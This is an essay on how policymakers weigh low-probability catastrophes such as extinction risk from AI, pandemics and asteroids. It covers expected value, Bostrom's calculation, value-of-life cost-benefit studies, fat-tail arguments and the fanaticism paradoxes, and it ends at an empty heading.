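# Weighing Low-Probability Catastrophes in Policy, and the Critique of Existential-Risk Reasoning in Security Politics

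## What it means to weigh a catastrophe by its probability

Some disasters, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact, are unlikely in any given year but would kill enormous numbers of people. Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing them, often with no past cases to learn from. One approach draws on economics and decision theory (the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain) and treats these disasters like any other risk. Its proponents multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause, then compare the result with the cost of prevention. Philosophers, economists and scholars of international security have criticized this method on several grounds, and the dispute has intensified as some proponents have applied it to human extinction.

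### Expected value

The disputed tool is expected value, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) describes ranking options by expected value as the standard view in decision theory, then spends most of the paper developing an alternative.

Suppose a river town faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $500 million of damage, and no damage otherwise. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million a year. A wall that stops the flood completely and costs $3 million a year, including construction and upkeep, leaves the town $2 million a year better off on average. At $8 million a year, the same wall would cost more than it saves. A more realistic wall might cut the annual chance of a flood from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss would then fall from $5 million to $1 million a year, so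 this wall is worth at most $4 million a year.

Rivers produce floods of every size, so engineers add up the damage from all of them, each weighted by its probability. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction* (2000) calls the total "expected annual damage", and according to the National Academies, US federal guidelines make it the main criterion for choosing flood projects. *Expected Annual Loss*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, describes a similar calculation for natural hazards in general. The agency multiplies the amount exposed to a hazard by how often the hazard occurs and by the share of the exposed amount that past events destroyed.

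Weighing losses by their probability is reasonable for floods partly because floods recur. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty years and a 63% chance in a century, and a national government has many rivers to manage. Tarsney sets out the general argument that, over a long enough series of independent gambles, maximising expected value will almost certainly do better than any given rival rule. Extinction can happen at most once, so its losses cannot average out over a series.

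Defenders of expected value have a second argument, which doesn't depend on gambles being repeated. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, they choose as if to maximise the expectation of some set of values. But those values only represent how the person ranks gambles, and the axioms don't require them to count every additional life equally.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

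A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a very large scale, such as the deaths of millions. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the second term. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft and the thinning of the ozone layer are both endurable, but the first is personal and the second is global. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

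American law uses a narrower definition. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. A related section, *§823 Report Required*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a report every ten years with expert estimates of these risks over the next thirty years. The estimates must give likelihood and consequences separately, and these are the two inputs to an expected-value calculation.

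Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why many researchers find extinction alone too narrow as a definition of existential catastrophe. A nuclear war might leave survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Either outcome could destroy most of what made humanity's future worth having without ending the species. Extinction also needs the qualifier "premature", since the universe will not support life forever.

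The usual argument that extinction is worse in kind than a disaster that kills half of humanity is that survivors can have descendants. Extinction removes everyone alive at the time and everyone who would have come after them, who could be vastly more numerous. This argument follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it.

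Greaves says that this is contested. It is much less clear that failing to create future people is a loss on person-affecting views, which count an outcome as bad only if it is bad for somebody. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad, and some writers think early human extinction would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the broad definition for a different reason. If an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach technological maturity, then a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress counts as one, and they doubt that many people would agree.

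*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the expected loss from an event as its probability multiplied by the average loss if it occurs, and points out that the formula does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future. Someone has to choose that value before doing the calculation, so arithmetic alone cannot settle how much weight a catastrophe should get.

### Bostrom's calculation

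Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has become the standard example of existential-risk calculus, which ranks policies by how much they change the probability of existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value at stake. The paper presents a modest version of this calculus and an extravagant one.

The modest version assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If a population of a billion lasts another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation. Bostrom expresses this as a hundred times the value of a million lives, which is the same number.

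The extravagant version allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers, and starts from 10⁵² possible future lives.

1. Give the figure of 10⁵² only a 1% chance of being correct, and count nothing for the other 99%. The expected number of future lives is 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰.
2. Take a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. A billionth of a billionth is 10⁻¹⁸ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut is 10⁻²⁰.
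3. Multiply the two. The cut is worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom, as quoted by Tarsney, states the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives. The correct multiple of a billion lives is 10²¹, so the published ratio is too small by a factor of ten billion. Readers who reworked the sum in an online discussion, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, found the same discrepancy, and one of them wondered how such an obvious mistake could have gone unnoticed.

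The slip understates Bostrom's case, so correcting it strengthens his conclusion. But an error of ten orders of magnitude makes no practical difference here, because multiplying 10⁵⁰ expected lives by almost any reduction in risk gives an overwhelming product. A cut in risk of 10⁻⁴¹ would still be worth a billion lives. This troubles Tarsney, who reads the calculation as advice to pass up enormous good in the present for a chance of success on the order of 10⁻³⁰, or in effect for any chance at all.

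Two of the numbers being multiplied deserve suspicion. The 1% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes something, and isn't based on the frequency of past cases. The 10⁻²⁰ has even less support, because Bostrom doesn't tie it to any particular policy. He uses it to show how small a reduction in risk would be enough.

### The probability of a catastrophe and the change a policy makes

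Public argument about existential risk is mostly about how probable the catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard answered a similar question beforehand, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% band.

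To value a policy, a government needs to know how much it would change the probability of catastrophe, which none of these figures shows. If a licensing law would lower a 5% risk to 4.9%, the change is 0.1 of a percentage point, or one in a thousand. Across the eight billion people now alive, that is eight million lives saved in expectation, without counting future generations. If the law would leave the risk at 5%, it has no value by this measure, however frightening that risk may be. Bostrom had already written in a 2002 paper that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is probable and if human action can change the probability.

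Asteroid detection shows that a policy can reduce a risk by only a small fraction and still have a large expected benefit. Big Think reports that a tracking programme called Spaceguard lowered the estimated yearly chance of an extinction-level impact from about one in 200 million to less than one in 15 billion, which is less than roughly one in 150 million over a century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill cites an estimate that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would cut the century's extinction risk by one in 300 billion, a two-thousandth of that upper bound. Assuming 10²⁴ future people, the summary calculates that every $100 spent would still yield about 300,000 additional lives in expectation.

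The Spaceguard figures are also easy to misread. The estimate fell a hundredfold because astronomers learned that most large asteroids were not on course for Earth. Tracking the asteroids did not change their paths, so the drop does not measure lives saved. The programme improved safety by creating a chance of warning in time to deflect an asteroid or stockpile food.

Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that saying a policy "cuts the risk by 20%" can mean two things. A relative cut of 20% lowers a risk from 10% to 8%. An absolute cut of 20 percentage points, the kind of cut Bostrom's calculations require, lowers a risk from 30% to 10%.

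They also need cuts in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the whole period, and here Thorstad finds a more serious problem. In the modest version of the calculation, humanity gains the full 10¹⁶ lives only if it survives ten million centuries in a row. If every century carries the same risk r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about two in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six. So a cut that looks negligible when stated for the whole period could require the risk per century to fall roughly a hundred thousandfold and stay there for as long as the Earth is habitable, and nobody alive today controls most of that period.

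How much damage this does depends on the assumption of constant risk. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, think that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. This is called the time of perils hypothesis. If they are right, averting a catastrophe this century also secures most of the long future, and the small cut in risk is nearly as valuable as Bostrom calculated. The dispute over the sum is therefore about what the next few centuries will be like. Thorstad largely leaves the hypothesis aside in this paper.

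Thorstad also finds, counterintuitively, that a high overall risk of extinction can make a given safety measure worth less. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had analysed a $250 billion biosecurity programme that reduces biological risk by 1% in relative terms. In the most favourable case, they put its cost at about 12 cents per year of life saved, but they ignored all other ways in which humanity might end. When Thorstad sets the total risk from all causes at 20% per century, the cost in the same case rises to $50, about 400 times the original figure, because many of the future people whom the programme would protect from disease would never exist anyway. That is still very cheap by the standards of most governments.

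### Three objections

Critics of weighing catastrophes by their probability make three main complaints, which often arrive together and are easier to judge apart.

One objection is that the probability is too small to count. It is directed at fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome can be better than any sure good. People who raise it may treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The force of the objection depends greatly on which probability they mean. Hardly anyone would call a 5% chance of extinction negligible, but one grant or regulation might change that chance only minutely, and the objection is strongest when applied to that change.

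Critics also object that an event without precedent has no usable probability. Any number assigned to it is a guess, and multiplying that guess by an astronomical value gives a large number that is still a guess. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known or can be well estimated, and of uncertainty when there are no good grounds for estimating them.

The remaining complaint is that officials who believe they are preventing the end of the world may claim emergency powers, silence opponents or start wars. Security scholars use the word "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.

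A person can hold any one of these and reject the other two. Tarsney argues that declining a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff is rationally permissible, but assumes throughout that people can assign precise probabilities to everything relevant. A RAND researcher writing in Scientific American takes nearly the opposite position. The researcher's team doubted that forecasts of AI-caused extinction, often between 0 and 10%, were of much value for making policy, but still studied in detail how AI could cause it, which suggests they did not think the danger was too small to matter. The two objections are also in slight tension, because a critic who dismisses a probability as too small must at least know that it lies below some threshold.

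Cremer and Kemp make the political complaint, though they also consider the study of human extinction overdue. They warn of "response risk", the danger that measures recommended against a catastrophe will do net harm. They also distrust expected-value methods, but their political worry does not depend on that distrust. Even with a perfectly reliable probability of 10%, they would still worry about what a frightened government would do with it. An advocate of expected value can share this worry and include the harm from emergency measures in the calculation.

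## The case for weighing catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis

The huge numbers in Bostrom's calculation come from counting people who do not exist yet. A more modest argument counts only the deaths a catastrophe would cause among people now alive, and prices them as governments already price deaths from car crashes and air pollution. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected benefits and costs in money terms, can then be used to judge whether prevention is worthwhile. Several economists and philosophers think it supports spending far more on prevention than governments now do.

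### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, inferred from what people pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them will die. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million, although none of them has put a price on certain death.

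Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, which is the usual method in Europe. They can also look at how much people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

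### Jones's sum and the comparison with Covid-19

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a value of $10 million per life to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000).

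The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more, so Jones spreads the payment out. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, he thinks spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well the spending works. He assigns no value to future generations in this calculation. He uses a 1% risk as his benchmark and considers it cautious, since AI researchers' median estimates are several times higher.

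Jones compares this with the US response to Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts the mortality risk at roughly 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice looks reasonable.

Jones admits that the analogy is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Also, since those 1.3 million people died anyway, the 4% didn't remove a 0.3% risk but prevented further deaths, and nobody knows exactly how many. The comparison is better evidence of what a rich country will put up with than of what it should spend. Jones had earlier built a model of what it should spend with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which valued avoiding the pandemic at 28% of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

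### How well the spending works

Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk doesn't justify spending $100,000 on something that barely reduces it, so Jones adds a formula for how spending lowers the risk. In his baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's August 2025 slides.

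Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, optimal spending falls to 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and the spending ineffective. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases.

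These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the value of $10 million per life that they start from. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at that value. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

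The problem seems to be the units. The model includes the risk reduction from ten years of payments, but it compares a life valued at 180 years of consumption with what amounts to one year's lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline falls to zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are presumably too high as well.

This weakens the case for spending less than it might seem, because the assumed effectiveness is a guess. Spending 1% of GDP for one year costs $850 per person. At $10 million per life, the spending pays for itself if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, or about one in 12,000. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 0.0035 points, so the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. That is quite possible for the first money spent on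 a neglected problem, but nobody has measured it.

Jones has suggested different amounts. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones's slides end with a lower figure, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, which he calls straightforward to justify. Spending that much for one year would break even if it lowered the risk by about one in 35,000.

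### A package of measures

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of policies passes a cost-benefit test. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) into a combined risk of 17% over the next century. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

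Their package includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 of a percentage point. They then choose assumptions that weaken the case for the package.

1. If five of every nine people die in a global catastrophe, a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
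2. Across 330 million Americans, that is about 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefits are counted. The authors think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

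The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so there isn't much room for error. Shulman and Thornley support the estimate with a thought experiment about a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment restates the estimate and gives no independent reason to believe it.

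The evidence for the pandemic measures is firmer, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

### Why they leave future generations out

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism but advise longtermists not to use its main argument with governments. They object that the argument, like Bostrom's calculation, justifies almost any sacrifice by living people for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. A government that took it seriously might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, or to build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove that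 government, and Shulman and Thornley add that there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy on people who reject it.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives every future generation the same weight as the present one, with a discount rate of zero in its main case and a horizon of around a million years. Shulman and Thornley warn against calculating benefits on longtermist assumptions and then applying the spending thresholds that governments use for ordinary policies. Governments that accepted every project justified in this way would spend more than most citizens would tolerate.

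They also claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures against extinction also save many living people, so they already pass a cost-benefit test. Later measures achieve less because earlier ones have already reduced the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point if it comes first, but only a quarter of a point if it comes second.

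This is plausible, though Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with invented numbers. The clearest exception is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because it would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. At $5 per person, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

### Do values for small risks extend to extinction?

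These calculations apply the price people put on small, familiar, individual risks to the death of nearly everyone. One objection is that the price per unit of risk has to fall as the risk grows, because someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk does not have $5 million to pay to avoid a 50% risk. Jones's step from one in 10,000 to 1% is already a hundredfold extrapolation.

This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley. Their package lowers each American's risk of dying by 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or about one in 18,000 a year. Although the catastrophe is enormous, this change in individual risk is close to those often used in studies of the value of life, which are around one in 10,000.

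It also matters that the victims would all die together. The calculation treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 180 million American deaths as equal to 180,000 certain but scattered deaths. The two are equivalent for someone who cares only about their own survival. But scattered deaths leave families and a working country, and people who care about these may find the single catastrophe much worse.

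Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an evolutionary version of this point. Children are a hedge against one's own death, and extinction removes that hedge. People may therefore accept risks to themselves that humanity as a whole should not accept. If so, the usual figure is too low for extinction. The manner of death could also justify a higher figure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the British Treasury have both recommended higher values for cancer deaths than for accidental ones, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that deaths from nuclear winter also warrant a higher value.

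A harder problem is that no market prices the risk of extinction. Roofers who take higher pay for dangerous work have some idea of how often roofers fall, but nobody has faced a comparable choice about extinction, so the figure is borrowed from other risks. It is still a reasonable place to start, because without it a cost-benefit analysis would tend to value deaths from catastrophes at zero. But the figure is too imprecise to justify a policy that passes only narrowly at $10 million a life.

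### How much risk faster growth could justify

Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. The probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad is often called "P(doom)". They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. In one, humans keep making the important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI makes those decisions. Consumption then grows by 30% a year, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future well-being at 3% a year.

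Well-being from consumption C, measured as a multiple of subsistence, is u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), and death counts as zero. θ, called relative risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If W₀ is total well-being without the takeover and W₁ is total well-being when the takeover goes well, the planner accepts a probability of extinction p if (1 − p) × W₁ > W₀.

At θ = 1.5, which the authors consider realistic, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 45% at θ = 1 and about 0.001% at θ = 2. It falls so sharply because, when θ is above 1, well-being can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Growth can add little to the well-being of a society already near that maximum, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

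The starting level of consumption matters as much as θ. The published thresholds fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, with θ = 1.5, a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption. Jones's $10 million value for a life, spread over forty remaining years, makes a year of life worth about four and a half years of consumption. If we lower the starting level until the formula gives Jones's value, the planner accepts a risk of about 20%. So the 0.28% does not follow from the values that governments ordinarily place on life.

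Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody can stop AI development. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With growth at 30% a year, the remaining eighth would match today's living standard after about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. They conclude that the world badly underinvests in AI safety, but they estimate only the value of complete safety, not how much safety a given budget would buy.

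### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

So far each calculation has used a single disaster of a fixed size. Most dangers come in many sizes, and the result of the analysis can depend on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the damage grows. Human height follows a normal distribution, in which extremes are very rare and nobody is nine feet tall. In a fat-tailed distribution, extremes are much more common. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of American share prices, whose largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. Under a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the expected maximum would be about 16%.

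He applies the idea to global warming. Climate scientists gave a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the distribution is normal, warming much above six degrees is unlikely. If it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. We can't tell from the observed data which shape is right.

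The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite, so that the cost-benefit calculation fails. His "dismal theorem" assumes that the distribution of possible losses has a fat enough tail and that the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being, has no lower limit. Well-being then falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

A simplified example shows why. With θ = 2, and no floor at subsistence, each halving of consumption doubles the loss of well-being, so k halvings produce a loss proportional to 2ᵏ. Suppose the probability of k halvings shrinks in proportion to 1/k³, which is a fat tail. Multiplying the loss by the probability gives each outcome's contribution to the expected loss, which is about 1 for ten halvings, 131 for twenty and nearly 40,000 for thirty. The contributions keep growing as the outcomes get worse,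 so the total grows without limit. With a normal distribution, the probabilities eventually fall faster than the losses grow, so the total is finite.

Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would justify spending nearly all of GDP on even a slight chance of preventing the worst outcomes. William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in 2009 that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but that his theorem holds only under limited conditions. Many uncertain situations do not meet them, because the distribution's tail is too thin or because well-being can fall only so far.

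The second condition is more doubtful. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, and seven halvings reduce it to about $440. People would starve at levels not far below that, so most of the infinite loss in the example comes from levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that extinction puts a lower limit on well-being, and that the risks people take every day show they don't treat death as infinitely bad.

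Setting a limit makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the limit chosen. In the example, stopping at twenty halvings gives an expected loss about fifty times as large as stopping at ten. Estimates of the cost of extinction also depend on the analyst's assumptions. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum, while valuing the lives of 330 million Americans alone at $10 million each gives $3,300 trillion. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth $600 million by the first figure and $3.3 billion by the second. An agency can work with a range this wide, though it could not work with an infinite loss.

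### American regulatory practice

Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (2023), instructs American agencies on how to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations under a 1993 executive order. The office replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but the office withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

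Phillips-Robins had proposed an amendment to that older text in 2022. It would require agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, taking account of fat tails. If the result depended on a very small and uncertain probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to make a convincing case in words. He prefers this to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before its probability is established. He also proposed that each relevant agency report annually on the catastrophic risks in its field, because Circular A-4 covers only regulations and much of what governments do about pathogens or nuclear weapons is not regulation.

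Requiring a case in words is a sensible protection against the problems in Jones's model and in Growiec and Prettner's, where one technical choice changes the answer by a large factor. It also has some basis in existing policy, since the 1993 order already tells agencies to consider benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider" (quoted in McCabe (2026), *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). But a persuasive story can also make a weak calculation seem sound, and the proposal gives no test for detecting this.

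Shulman and Thornley's claim that their approach is politically feasible depends partly on cost-benefit analysis being well established in Washington. Recent practice is mixed. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and smog. It said the figures implied more certainty than was justified, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). McCabe, a former EPA official, objects that decision-makers can no longer clearly compare a rule's health benefits with its costs. If the EPA considers estimates for air pollution too uncertain after decades of research, it is unlikely to accept estimates for human extinction. The Transportation Department moved the other way in April 2026, with a regulation that requires a cost-benefit analysis for each new rule or a reasoned explanation of why none is warranted, according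 to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round a small and uncertain risk of disaster down to zero, as in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that radioactive waste, once sealed in a permanent underground store, would release nothing into the environment. The Commission acknowledged the uncertainty, but it judged the chance of a leak to be small and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same assessment. The Court upheld the decision and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The ruling does not require agencies to round down, and Phillips-Robins would instruct them not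 to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

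## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. He wanted to resolve a puzzle about a gambling game with infinite expected winnings. Philosophers still use the game to ask whether anyone should follow expected value when an enormous outcome has a tiny probability.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

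In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if tails comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling with each flip. The chance that the game ends on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value. The game can last any number of flips, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money should give everything they own to play once, although half of all games pay $2 and only one in 512 pays more than $1,000.

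In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, gave the classic answer that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If every doubling of the prize adds the same amount of well-being, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. That answer is much less convincing for lives. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes a coin that produces 2ⁿ happy lives instead of dollars. If each life counts as much as the last, the expected value is infinite again, and flipping the coin is better than saving any fixed number of people.

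Pascal's mugging has the same structure, but with a finite reward. An unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. Suppose the wallet is worth 100 units and the reward 10²⁰. If the chance that the stranger is honest is one in 10¹⁶, the expected reward is 10,000 units, so paying has positive expected value. If the chance is one in 10¹⁹, the expected reward is only 10 units, less than the wallet is worth. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and the mugger can always promise more. Bigger promises are harder to believe, but this protects the victim only if credibility falls at least as fast as the reward grows.

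The man's trouble comes from fanaticism, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some finite utility U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, since pU is greater than u for any U greater than u/p.

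Catastrophe policy mostly involves fanaticism about losses, which Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, calls negative fanaticism. This is the view that, however small the probability, some disaster is so bad that accepting a heavy certain loss is better than running the risk. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, observes that many people find this easier to accept than the version about gains. Neither version is defined by large sacrifices alone. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that a decision theory that required enormous sacrifices only when the payoff was likely would be demanding but not fanatical.

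### A chain of attractive trades

Rejecting fanaticism is hard. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Chance of getting the years | Years of happy life |
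|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 693 | about 50% | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 2,302 | about 10% | 10²³⁰² |
| 20,713 | about one in a billion | 10²⁰⁷¹³ |

Each trade looks excellent, because it raises the expected number of years almost tenfold and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. Yet someone who accepts every trade exchanges a certain year of life for near-certain death that night. In the original story, the devil makes 50,000 trades, which leaves less than a one in 10²¹ chance of surviving the night.

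Any theory that ranks such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical: a sure thing, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is timid: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

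If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can outweigh each small drop in probability, so there is a chain in which every step is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning, which makes the theory reckless. The proof does not depend on the specific numbers 0.999 and ten.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to other writers. The best-known objection to non-transitive preferences is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original item back and less money. Most people who want to avoid recklessness therefore look for a tolerable form of timidity.

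### Ignoring small probabilities

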